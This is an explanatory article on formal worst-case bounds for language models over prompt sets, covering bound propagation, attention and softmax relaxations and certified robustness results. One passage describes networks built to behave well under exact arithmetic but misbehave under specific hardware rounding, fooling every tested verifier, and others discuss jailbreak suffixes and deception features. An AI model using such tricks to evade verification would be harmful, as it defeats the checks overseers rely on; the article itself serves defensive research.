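# Formal worst-case bounds on language model behavior over sets of prompts

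## What does it mean to bound a language model over a set of prompts?

A worst-case bound on a language model is a number that some measured property of the model's behavior cannot exceed for any prompt in a stated set. The bound is formal if it comes with a mathematical proof, and the number and proof together make a certificate. The property might be the probability that the model outputs a particular dangerous string, or the activation of an internal unit that researchers associate with deception. The set might contain a few thousand paraphrases of one question, or every prompt the model can accept. In ordinary safety testing, testers run the model on prompts they have, or on prompts an attacker can find, and record what happens. Their results hold only for the prompts they ran, while a certificate would also cover the untested prompts in the set.

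The software that computes such bounds is called a verifier. Researchers in neural network verification first worked on image classifiers and small control networks, such as those that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision, and turned to language models only later. As of December 2026, published certificates cover small text classifiers, single attention heads and single layers, but no whole modern language model.

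Alignment researchers wanted such guarantees before the current generation of chatbots existed. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argued in early 2018 that good average performance is not enough for a system that could quickly do irreversible damage. He listed three ways to work on the worst case: adversarial training (searching for inputs that cause a catastrophe and training the model on them), verification, and transparency (looking inside the model for the conditions under which it would misbehave). An adversarial search may miss some failures however long it runs, and verification would address this weakness. Christiano saw two obstacles to verification. Proving anything about a model that does interesting work is computationally very hard, and someone has to write down what the proof should rule out. He thought the second problem looked, at first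 sight, more like a deal-breaker.

Both obstacles remain, and ARC itself now aims for something weaker than proof. One ARC researcher describes a plan to estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior from a model's weights, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimates rely on heuristic assumptions that may have no rigorous justification.

### From a prompt to a next token

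Nearly every current language model is a transformer, and a verifier has to follow the model's arithmetic. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token corresponds to one row of a large table, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the token's embedding. The prompt is then a sequence of vectors, one for each position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats each vector as a running total, called the residual stream, to which every later component adds something it computes from the current vector.

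Attention heads carry information between positions. A head multiplies the vector at the current position by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vectors at this and all earlier positions by two other matrices, which gives a key and a value for each position. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension d, is the score of that position. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become positive weights adding up to one. For position i, with query q_i and keys k_j, the weight on position j is

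a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d), where m runs over all positions up to i.

The head adds up the values with these weights, applies one more matrix and writes the result into the residual stream.

Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. Each multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Layer normalization comes before each attention or feed-forward block. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The system picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.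 Transformers used as classifiers end in one score per class, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Much of the verification work on text concerns these classifiers.

Some of the bounds that safety researchers want concern the inside of the model. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model whose activation researchers read as the presence of a concept. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the model's internal vectors, and the direction it learns can serve as a feature. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rebuild an internal vector by combining a few directions from a large dictionary, and each direction in the dictionary is a candidate feature.

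### The problem

Let S be the prompt set, g(p) the measured quantity when the model receives prompt p, and t a threshold. The task is to prove that

max g(p) ≤ t, where p ranges over S.

The left-hand side is the worst case. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who developed the first verifier for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, wrote the problem as a minimum instead. Their model sorted texts into two classes, and they asked how small the lead of the correct class's score over the wrong one's could become anywhere in the set, which was a continuous region around the word embeddings. If the smallest lead is above zero, no input in the set changes the classification. Setting g to minus the lead and t to zero gives the form above, except when the two scores tie. Computing the smallest lead exactly is NP-hard, so Shi and colleagues compute a provable lower bound on it.

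An attack searches S for a bad prompt, and any prompt it finds gives a lower bound on the worst case. A verifier proves an upper bound. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the best attack has found a prompt with g = 0.3, and the verifier has certified 0.8. The worst case then lies between 0.3 and 0.8, so we don't know whether the model meets the threshold. A better attack might find a prompt with g = 0.6, which would show that the model fails, or a tighter proof might lower the upper bound to 0.45, which would show that it meets the threshold. An attack alone can't show that the model meets the threshold unless it tries every prompt in S.

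### Proved, refuted or unknown

A verifier can therefore return "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if everything it reports as true is true, which for bounds means that it never reports a number below the real worst case. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use a looser definition of completeness, under which a verifier is complete if it returns "true" for every true property. They point out that an attack that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" when it finds none is complete under this definition, even though its answer does not prove the property.

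A verifier's failure to prove a model safe is not evidence that the model is unsafe. Most fast verifiers use over-approximation, which means they bound a larger, simpler set of behaviors than the model really has. That bound may cross the threshold even when the model's real worst case stays below it. *FAME* (2026), which applies verifiers to the explanation of neural network decisions, describes this result as a "don't know" state, in which the property holds but the verifier cannot prove it. In the extreme case the bound is vacuous, such as a certificate that a probability is at most 1, which is correct for every model.

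At the field's annual competition in 2026, a tool earned ten points for either a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing for an unknown or a timeout, and lost 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, found counterexamples to 1,182 and left about 200 unsettled. Those 200 may well include networks that satisfy their specification.

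The penalty is heavy because even when an algorithm has been proved sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools produced at least one incorrect result, a count that includes missing counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one, the fourth-placed NeuralSAT had 94, and an early prototype named Agate had 955. False proofs are hard to catch because usually nobody knows the right answer to a difficult problem. One set of competition problems, SoundnessBench, therefore contains counterexamples that its designers planted where standard attacks are likely to miss them.

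A proof about a network also may not hold once the network is deployed, because verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, while hardware rounds, and the order of operations affects the rounding. In double precision with rounding down, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes to 0, and 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but in which a difference of this kind triggers misbehavior in one particular computing environment. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The attack requires a malicious builder who knows where the network will run, so it matters most for models from untrusted sources. The risk is smaller for an honestly built model, though a certificate that clears its threshold by a tiny margin could still fail in deployment.

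### Which prompts?

A certificate's value depends on the set it covers, and the sets in the literature differ enormously in size. The most modest kind uses synonyms. Someone fixes a sentence and, for each of several positions, lists a few words that ought not to change the meaning. Ten positions with five options each give 5^10 prompts, or about 9.8 million, which a computer running a thousand prompts a second can check in under three hours without a verifier. With twenty such positions, the same computer would need about 3,000 years. Even these substitutions can cause many errors. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) reports that when an attacker could choose the substitutions, the accuracy of normally trained models fell to 8 percent on film reviews and to 41 percent on a test of inference between sentences.

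A free suffix is closer to how people attack chatbots. The attacker keeps a forbidden request fixed and appends any tokens, including gibberish, as many automated jailbreaks do. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token suffix has 50,257^20 possible values, about 10^94.

A set of prompts can also be defined by limiting the number of edits and letting them fall anywhere. In a prompt of 100 tokens, up to three replacements from the same vocabulary give about 2 × 10^19 prompts. If each position instead has a list of four permitted alternatives, the count drops to about 10.4 million, so the freedom in each edit matters far more here than the choice of where to edit. Researchers often ask how many edits the model can withstand. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) explains that an attack can give only an upper bound on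 this number. A successful attack with four replaced words shows that the model does not withstand four, but leaves open whether it withstands three. The paper's search method therefore tries to find adversarial examples with as few replacements as possible.

Finally, a safety argument would ideally cover the set of all prompts up to the context length, which is the longest input the model accepts. For GPT-2, whose context length is 1,024 tokens, this set has about 10^4,814 members, and current models accept far longer inputs. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, note that a sound verifier that can only query the model would in the worst case have to query every prompt in such a set. They conclude that practical verification needs sets with structure, meaning a compact description that a proof can work on without listing the members. Most verifiers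 for text get this structure by replacing the list of tokens with a continuous region of embeddings around it.

### Which quantity?

The simplest quantity to bound is a next-token logit margin, the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens. A bound could show, for example, that the first word of a refusal scores higher than the first word of compliance on every prompt in S. If the system always picks the highest-scoring token, a positive margin over every rival determines the choice. If the system samples, the margin determines only the odds. A margin of 2 makes the favored token about 7.4 times as likely as its rival, so the system will still sometimes choose the rival.

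The probability of a given string is nearly as easy to define. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, write it as a product of next-token probabilities,

P(s | p) = P(s_1 | p) × P(s_2 | p, s_1) × … × P(s_n | p, s_1, …, s_(n−1)),

where s_1 to s_n are the tokens of the string. A feature's activation has an exact formula too, typically the dot product of an internal vector with the feature's direction. What the number means is less certain. As Ferrando and colleagues stress, an accurate probe shows that a representation correlates with a property, without showing that the model uses that information. A proof that a "deception" feature stays low is a proof about the feature.

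People mostly care about harm, which has no such formula. A person can judge whether an answer is harmful, but nobody can write that judgment into a theorem, so the usual approach is to use a substitute. Wadhwa and colleagues require an oracle, a fixed procedure that reads a complete response and returns yes or no. It may be a string match, a program that scans code for security flaws, a trained classifier, or another language model run without randomness. Their verifier bounds the probability that the response to one prompt passes the oracle, and labels the prompt safe, risky or, when the bounds are too wide to tell, open. They state that the guarantee is relative to the oracle. If the oracle is a classifier that misses a kind of harm, the certificate does not cover that harm either. This is Christiano's specification problem, which a faster verifier would not solve.

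Even with a perfect oracle, a bound on one next token would not bound the text that follows. It does help for a single fixed string, whose probability is a product of token probabilities, none greater than 1. If the first token has probability at most 0.001 on every prompt in S, so does the whole string. But a harmful answer can be worded in countless ways and open with almost any word, including an apology. To bound the second token, the proof has to cover every prompt in S followed by every possible first token. By the twenty-first token, the set has grown by a factor of 10^94, the same as with the free suffix.

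Small risks also add up over a long answer. Suppose a verifier did cover all those continuations, and proved that each generated token has at most a 0.1 percent chance of turning the answer harmful. Over 500 tokens, that guarantee would still allow a 39 percent chance that at least one of them does.

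## How does bound propagation work on a transformer?

Bound propagation takes a region of inputs and computes, one operation at a time, upper and lower bounds on every number inside the model. The bounds on the final number give the certificate. In most work on text, that number is the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score, and the region is a ball of perturbation radius ε around one word's embedding, with the other words held fixed. Researchers measure the change to the embedding by its Euclidean length (ℓ2), the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates (ℓ1), or the largest absolute change to any coordinate (ℓ∞). To find the largest radius a verifier can certify, they double ε until the proof fails, then use binary search to locate the point of failure.

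### Intervals

The simplest method keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each number. To add two numbers, it adds their lowest values and their highest values. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the two ends of the range. The usual nonlinear function in verified models is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which turns the range [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)].

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons a = ReLU(x + 0.5) and b = ReLU(x), and output y = a − b. The true maximum of y is 0.5, reached whenever x ≥ 0. Interval propagation bounds a between 0 and 1.5 and b between 0 and 1, so its upper bound on y is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. For y to equal 1.5, x would have to be 1 when computing a and at most 0 when computing b. The bound is loose because interval propagation doesn't track that a and b depend on the same x.

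### Linear bounds, carried backwards

A tighter method encloses each number between two linear functions of earlier numbers. If the range [l, u] of a ReLU's input does not cross zero, the ReLU is already linear there and nothing is lost. If it does cross zero, the upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the curve, and the lower bound can be any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

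αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example, the input of neuron a runs from −0.5 to 1.5, which gives a ≤ 0.75x + 0.75. For neuron b, the lower line is b ≥ αx. Subtracting gives

y ≤ (0.75 − α)x + 0.75,

and the largest value of the right-hand side for x between −1 and 1 is 0.75 + |0.75 − α|. With α = 0 the bound is 1.5, no better than intervals. With α = 1 it is 1, and with α = 0.75 it is 0.75. The remaining gap to the true maximum of 0.5 is the price of replacing two bent curves with straight lines.

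Any slope between 0 and 1 therefore gives a sound bound. Shi and colleagues use a fixed rule, with slope 0 if u is smaller than |l| and slope 1 otherwise, because this leaves the smallest area between the two lines. α,β-CROWN, the 2026 competition winner, uses gradient descent to tune the slopes, which are the α in its name, and make the final bound as tight as it can.

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), both designed for networks simpler than transformers, carry such lines backwards from the output. For an upper bound, the verifier writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last layer. It replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. The result is a linear function of the layer before. The verifier repeats the step until only the input is left and the bound has the form w · x + c. Over a ball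 of radius ε around the original input x_0, the largest value of that expression is

w · x_0 + c + ε‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w if the ball is Euclidean, and a matching measure of length for the other two kinds of ball. Each ReLU needs its own l and u before it can have lines at all, so the verifier runs this procedure for every layer in turn, from the first to the last.

A verifier can also propagate the linear bounds forwards from the input, which takes less computation but gives looser bounds. This is because the gaps between the upper and lower bounds add up in absolute value from layer to layer, whereas in backward propagation positive and negative weights can partly cancel before the verifier takes any maximum.

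### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes a set of vectors as a center plus fixed directions, called generators, each multiplied by a coefficient that ranges from −1 to 1. Two numbers that share a coefficient move together, so a zonotope keeps some of the dependence that intervals lose. As *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) explains, a zonotope passes through a matrix multiplication without loss. At a nonlinear function, the verifier rescales the zonotope and adds new generators to cover the error.

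In the example, x can serve as a coefficient. The usual zonotope for a ReLU gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Neuron a becomes 0.75x + 0.5625, plus or minus 0.1875, and neuron b becomes 0.5x + 0.25, plus or minus 0.25, so their difference is at most 1. This bound is tighter than the one from intervals and looser than a linear bound with a well-chosen slope, which is the usual order of precision.

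*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces zonotopes to a 2005 paper by Antoine Girard on systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, and dates their first use on neural networks to 2018. The number of generators grows with every nonlinear operation, so verifiers drop some of them, which loosens the bound but speeds up the computation.

### Attention multiplies two uncertain numbers

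An attention head multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, whereas a feed-forward layer multiplies them by fixed weights. The head multiplies queries by keys, which both depend on the prompt, and then multiplies the attention weights by the values. The lines and chords used to bound functions of one variable don't cover these products.

Suppose one coordinate q of a query lies between q_L and q_U, and the matching coordinate k of a key lies between k_L and k_U. Since q − q_L and k_U − k are both at least zero, so is their product. Multiplying out and rearranging gives an upper bound on qk that is linear in q and k, in other words a plane:

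qk ≤ k_U q + q_L k − q_L k_U.

The same argument with q_U − q and k − k_L gives another:

qk ≤ k_L q + q_U k − q_U k_L.

The surface of the product qk is shaped like a saddle. Two planes bound it from above. The first touches it where q is lowest or k is highest, and the second touches it along the two opposite edges. Each is therefore loosest at the corner farthest from the edges it touches. Shi and colleagues proved that these two planes tie for the smallest average gap to the surface among all planes that bound it from above, and their verifier always uses the first. Two matching planes bound the surface from below.

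A small average gap can still mean a poor bound. Let q and k both lie between −1 and 1, and suppose that they depend on the same number t, with q = t and k = −t. Their product is −t², which never exceeds 0. The planes become

q − k + 1 = 1 + 2t and −q + k + 1 = 1 − 2t.

As t runs from −1 to 1, each plane alone reaches a maximum of 3. Any weighted average of two valid upper bounds is also a valid upper bound, and weighting the two planes equally gives the constant 1, the tightest bound any weighted average of them can give. Plain intervals also give 1, so in this case a verifier that uses only one plane gets a looser bound than the crudest method.

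A query in a typical head has 64 coordinates, and the head divides the sum of the products by √64 = 8. If all 64 coordinates behave like the example, the true score is never above 0, but the best mixture gives an upper bound of 64 × 1 / 8 = 8, and a single plane gives 24. Softmax exponentiates the score, so raising it from 0 to 8 multiplies that position's unnormalized weight by e^8, or about 3,000. The verifier then has to allow for the head attending almost entirely to this position, which the real head cannot do. Keys that are exact opposites of queries are an extreme case, but some dependence of this kind is normal because a head computes both from the same vectors.

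### Softmax

Shi and colleagues split softmax into operations that they can bound separately: an exponential for each score, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. The exponential curves upwards, so the line through its end points bounds it from above and any tangent bounds it from below. If the tangent fell to zero or below, the bounds could allow the sum in the denominator to be zero, and its reciprocal would have no upper limit. To keep the tangent positive over the whole range, they place the tangent point less than 1 above the lowest score. They use the planes again to bound the final product.

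One drawback of bounding softmax piece by piece is that the bounds no longer force the attention weights to add up to one. Several later papers treat softmax more as a whole. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the straight lines with curved bounds that an optimizer can still handle, and shows by proof or numerical comparison that they are tighter than the earlier linear ones. One family of these bounds uses the logarithm of the summed exponentials. *GaLileo*, a 2024 method, keeps linear bounds but computes them for softmax as a function of all the scores at once. It certified radii up to 3.24 times those of Shi and colleagues' verifier in similar time.

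If only a separate range is known for each score, the smallest output a head can produce with fixed values can be computed exactly. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) proves that this minimum always occurs with every score at one end of its range. With K positions there are 2^K such combinations, but only K + 1 need to be checked. These are the combinations in which the positions with the smallest values take their highest scores and the rest take their lowest, so they can be found by sorting the positions by value. For three positions with values 1, 2 and 3 and scores between −1 and 1, the four candidate outputs are 2, 1.32, 1.60 and 2, so the head's minimum output is about 1.32.

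On small attention models that tell handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify from 20 to 78 percent when each pixel could change by up to 0.03. On all ten digits, with changes of up to 0.02, the share rose only from 3 to 13 percent. In a synthetic test with 128 positions, the average gap between the certificate and the best attack was 0.54, compared with 0.68 using the bounds of Wei and colleagues. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also proved that no sound method can get a tighter bound if it is given only a separate range for each score. So unless the attacks fell far short of the true worst case, most of the remaining looseness in that test comes from treating the scores as independent of each other and of the values.

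Another option is to change the model. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, replaced softmax with sparsemax, which also produces weights that add up to one but is piecewise linear. An optimization solver could then find the exact smallest input change that flips a prediction. Their transformers, which predicted whether a car was about to leave its lane, tended to be less robust than plain feed-forward networks of similar size, though generally more accurate.

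### Layer normalization

In layer normalization, dividing by the standard deviation loosens the bounds a lot. Computing the standard deviation requires squaring each entry's distance from the mean. When the range of that distance includes zero, the best linear lower bound on the square is 0. If this happens for many entries, the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes tiny, and the upper bound on the normalized vector becomes huge.

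Shi and colleagues avoided the problem by training models without the division, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point. They compared the certified radius with the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the model's answer. In one-layer models trained on Yelp reviews, the certified ℓ2 radius averaged 48 percent of that distance without the division and 0.13 percent with it. In two-layer models, the figures were 14 percent and 0.016 percent. Liao and colleagues dropped the division for the same reason. Most of the radii published for transformers therefore belong to models altered to make verification easier, and a verifier for an ordinary language model would have to handle the division.

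### The first transformer verifiers

Shi and colleagues tested their method on sentiment classifiers with one to three layers, four attention heads and vectors of 256 numbers. The training data were Yelp reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. For each model, they took ten correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 words, let one word's embedding vary at a time, and averaged the results over all positions. The table gives ℓ2 distances.

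| Model | Certified radius, intervals | Certified radius, linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 3.1 × 10^−4 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 2.2 × 10^−7 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 7.1 × 10^−10 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 layer | 2.7 × 10^−4 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 layers | 3.8 × 10^−7 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 layers | 6.7 × 10^−10 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

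Interval bounds are useless here because the radius they can certify shrinks by a factor of 300 or more with each added layer. Linear bounds certify much larger radii, but these also shrink with depth, while the distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changes. Shi and colleagues left out large pretrained models such as BERT because they considered them too hard to bound tightly with the methods of the time.

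Speed was the other difficulty. In an attention layer, every position depends on every other, so a fully backward calculation must keep a matrix of coefficients for each pair of positions. Shi and colleagues instead calculated bounds forwards through the attention layers, writing them as linear functions of the changed word alone, and backwards through the rest. In a test on smaller Yelp models, the fully backward method took 140 seconds and certified an average ℓ2 radius of 0.947. The combined method took 26 seconds and certified 0.946. A method that went forwards nearly all the way took 12 seconds but certified only 0.599.

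A year later, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) brought zonotopes to transformers with a verifier called DeepT, described in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*. Ordinary zonotopes suit regions in which each coordinate has its own separate range, so the team extended zonotopes to handle ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls as well. They also restored the lost constraint that attention weights add up to one. They report average radii 28 times larger than the state of the art. But Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, say that DeepT is much more efficient than the backward method of Shi and colleagues but does not give better results. Both accounts may be right, because Shi and colleagues had a fast mixed version and a slow backward one, and the factor of 28 is probably a comparison with the fast one.

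### Mixing the planes

For six years, verifiers that used linear bounds on attention products kept to one fixed plane. Two groups changed this in 2026. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, call their method BuFFeT. Write U1 and U2 for the two upper planes. At any given point the tightest bound is the smaller of the two, but the minimum of two planes has a crease, and carrying creased surfaces through the network would make the number of cases grow exponentially. BuFFeT avoids this by writing the minimum with a ReLU:

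min(U1, U2) = U1 − ReLU(U1 − U2).

The verifier then replaces the ReLU with its lower line, of slope α, as in a feed-forward layer. The result is

U1 − α(U1 − U2) = (1 − α)U1 + αU2,

which is a single plane again and a mixture of the other two. With α = 0 it is the plane that Shi and colleagues used. The practical gain is that every technique for choosing ReLU slopes now applies to attention.

BuFFeT has two versions. The faster one, r-BuFFeT, uses the area rule to set α to 0 or 1 for each product. In the example with q = t and k = −t, it would use either plane and the bound would stay at 3. The slower one, o-BuFFeT, starts with initial slopes, computes the final margin, and adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent until the margin becomes positive or time runs out. In the same example, it can find α = 0.5 and lower the bound to 1.

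Liu and colleagues tested ten classifiers, five for each of two datasets. The five were models with one, two, three and six layers, plus TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. They ran 140 tasks on each classifier, and in each task one word's embedding could move within an ℓ1 ball. The baseline was the verifier of Shi and colleagues. At one layer, all three methods certified similar radii. This is expected, because when only one word changes, most of the products that form the first layer's scores have one fixed factor, which makes both planes exact. From the second layer on, every position is uncertain. At six layers, r-BuFFeT certified radii up to 1.8 times the baseline's, and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT, the best ratio was about 2.7. Although the gradient search can get stuck, o-BuFFeT did worse than the baseline on only one task, while r-BuFFeT did worse on several.

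The better radii take much longer to compute. For the six-layer SST model, finding the largest certified radius took 973 seconds on average with o-BuFFeT, 13 seconds with r-BuFFeT and 11 seconds with the baseline. Across all ten models, o-BuFFeT was between 34 and 97 times slower than the baseline. That ratio did not grow with depth, since each step of the search takes about as long as one run of the baseline.

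The factor of 3.6 is a maximum, and typical gains look smaller. Huang and colleagues reached the same mixture by different reasoning. Every mixture of the two planes has the same average gap as either plane alone, so the average gap can't be used to choose among them. They focus instead on the gap at the input where the model comes closest to changing its answer. That input isn't known in advance, so they too tune the mixture for the final margin. On three-layer models, their average certified ℓ2 radius rose from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp and from 0.271 to 0.279 on SST, gains of 9 and 3 percent. In a small comparison by Liu and colleagues on a three-layer SST model at a fixed radius, mixing the planes improved the certified margin by 0.5 percent on average, the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues improved it by 1.2 percent, and both together improved it by 1.6 percent. Mixing planes seems to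 matter most in deeper models, where the baseline is weakest.

These experiments also make some simplifications. The one- to six-layer models that Liu and colleagues trained omit the variance term from normalization. All ten models are encoders, which read a whole text and return a class, so the results don't cover generated text. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) also points out that changing a word's embedding can represent substituting that word, but not inserting, deleting or swapping words.

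### Do the certified balls contain real synonyms?

A certified ball covers word substitutions only if it contains the embeddings of other words. Shi and colleagues, Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues all report radii without counting the words inside them. As a rough check using the table above, the certified radius in the three-layer Yelp model is 7 percent of the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer. The certificate would cover a synonym only if it were about 15 times closer to the original word than that nearest word is. In the three-layer SST model, the synonym would have to be about 3.4 times closer, which is more plausible. Liu and colleagues concede that such a ball may contain few meaningful words, and that applying their method directly to text may therefore have limited practical value.

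When only one word changes, it is simpler to try every word in the vocabulary at each position, and the result is exact. Shi and colleagues found the nearest harmful word this way. At a thousand prompts a second, a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's takes less than a minute per position. Verifiers become necessary when several words change at once, but the radii are then even smaller. With two words changing, Shi and colleagues certified average radii of 0.035 on Yelp and 0.083 on SST for three-layer models, about half of what they got with one, even though the sentences were shorter. Huang and colleagues left out experiments with more than three words because the radii would have become too small to compare methods.

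The best evidence that bound propagation can cover real synonyms comes from Bonaert and colleagues, who certified classifiers on long sequences in which each word could be replaced by any of its listed synonyms. They report a high success rate on sequences for which checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer than certification. The relevant region for this test contains each word's listed synonyms, however far they lie from the word, and is not simply the largest ball the verifier can certify.

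## How are discrete tokens turned into sets a verifier can handle?

Bound propagation needs a continuous region, but the allowed words are separate points in embedding space. Researchers therefore enclose the points in a shape and bound the model's behavior over the whole shape. The bound is sound because the shape contains every allowed word's embedding. The shape also contains infinitely many points that don't correspond to any word, and the verifier has to prove the property for those too. If the model violates the property at one of them, the proof fails, even though no prompt could produce that input.

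### Balls, boxes and hulls

The ball from the previous section is such a shape if its radius reaches the farthest allowed word. A box spans the lowest to the highest value of each coordinate among the allowed words' embeddings. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape containing them, and consists of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that add up to one.

Suppose the list has three tokens, with embeddings (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the measured quantity is min(x1, x2). It is 0 at every token, so the true worst case is 0. The hull is the triangle between the tokens, where the quantity reaches 1 at (1, 1), halfway between the second and third tokens. The box is a square, where the quantity reaches 2 at (2, 2), the corner with no token. For a ball, the result depends on which token is the original. A ball centered on (0, 0) needs a radius of 2 to contain all three tokens,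 and the quantity reaches about 1.41 inside it. A ball centered on (2, 0) needs a radius of about 2.83, and the quantity reaches about 2.73. The model would meet a threshold of 0.5, but no verifier could prove this from any of these shapes, however precisely it computes the network's arithmetic.

Replacing the tokens with their hull doesn't raise the maximum of a linear function. At a weighted average of tokens, the function equals the same weighted average of its values at the tokens, which can't exceed the largest of them. For x1 + x2, the maximum is 2 over both the tokens and the hull, but 4 over the box. The hull doesn't raise the maximum of convex functions such as max(x1, x2) either, because their value at a weighted average is at most the weighted average of their values. It can raise the maximum when a function is higher between the tokens than at any of them. A network can produce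 such a function by giving a ReLU a negative weight, as in min(x1, x2) = x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2).

In a transformer without layer normalization, the first layer's queries, keys and values are linear in the embeddings, so the convex hull gives their exact ranges. It also gives the exact range of an attention score between two different positions, because the score is linear in each word's embedding when the other is fixed. The bounds become inexact after that, although an exact method exists for a single attention head with listed substitutions.

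Computing the faces of a hull is infeasible in high dimensions. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, estimate that it takes on the order of p^(m/2) steps for p points in m dimensions, compared with m × p for a zonotope and m for a box. By that estimate, ten words with 300-number embeddings would take about 10^150 steps. A verifier that only needs the range of a linear function over the hull can evaluate the function at each word instead of computing the faces.

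### When only a few words may change

If an attacker may change any word but only a few at a time, using a separate box for each position includes inputs the attacker can't produce. Every position needs a box because any word might change, but together the boxes allow all the words to change at once. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) proposes a tighter shape, called a simplex.

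In a two-word example, each word is represented by one number, and replacing a word changes its number from 0 to 1. With one change allowed, the possible sentences are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The box around these points also contains (1, 1), where both words have changed, but their convex hull does not. For up to δ changes, the method multiplies each single change by δ and takes the hull of the results. With δ = 2, the corners are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle's sides double in length, and it now contains (1, 1), as it should when both words may change.

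This works in general because a sentence with δ changes is the average of δ single changes, each stretched by a factor of δ. With M possible single changes, the simplex has M + 1 corners, while the number of sentences grows exponentially with δ. The drawback is that the corner (2, 0) moves the first word twice as far as any allowed replacement does. The verifier runs every corner through the first layer, records the lowest and highest value of each neuron, and uses plain intervals for the remaining layers.

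### From a few synonyms to the whole vocabulary

Adding a token to the list can enlarge the shape but never shrink it. As a rough model, suppose each coordinate of the embeddings follows a bell curve. On average, the highest of five values is then about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 50,000 is about 4.2 above. A corner of the box around a whole vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would therefore be about four times as far from the center as a typical token.

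Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, point out that if any token may replace any other at any position, the boxes contain every sentence of the same length as the original, which makes verification impossible. No method could verify a useful classifier over all these sentences, because it has to give different answers for different sentences. A safety property, such as a cap on the probability of one dangerous string, could in principle hold for every sentence, but the verifier would have to prove it over these enormous boxes.

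Certificates can fail long before the set of allowed tokens reaches the whole vocabulary. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) describes certificates for classifiers that read a text one token at a time. The method draws a box around a set of allowed tokens and uses that box at every position of a context of any length. The tests used frequent, neutral tokens. With a single repeated token, one family of models trained for certification provably kept its answer on 53 to 94 percent of documents. With 64 tokens, no model of this kind exceeded 5 percent, apart from degenerate ones. Part of the drop may come from answers that actually change, since 64 tokens allow far more contexts than one.

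Certified regions can be very small compared with the distance to a word that changes the classifier's answer. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, certified balls around single words in small classifiers and divided each radius by the diameter of the embedding space. On film-review sentences, the average certified radius was 0.7 percent of the diameter with 50-number GloVe word embeddings and 0.2 percent with 100-number ones. In the 50-number case, the nearest replacement they found that changed the answer was on average 65 percent of the diameter away, about 90 times the certified radius. The 65 percent is an overestimate, because they counted a full diameter whenever their search found no such word, but the gap is still very large.

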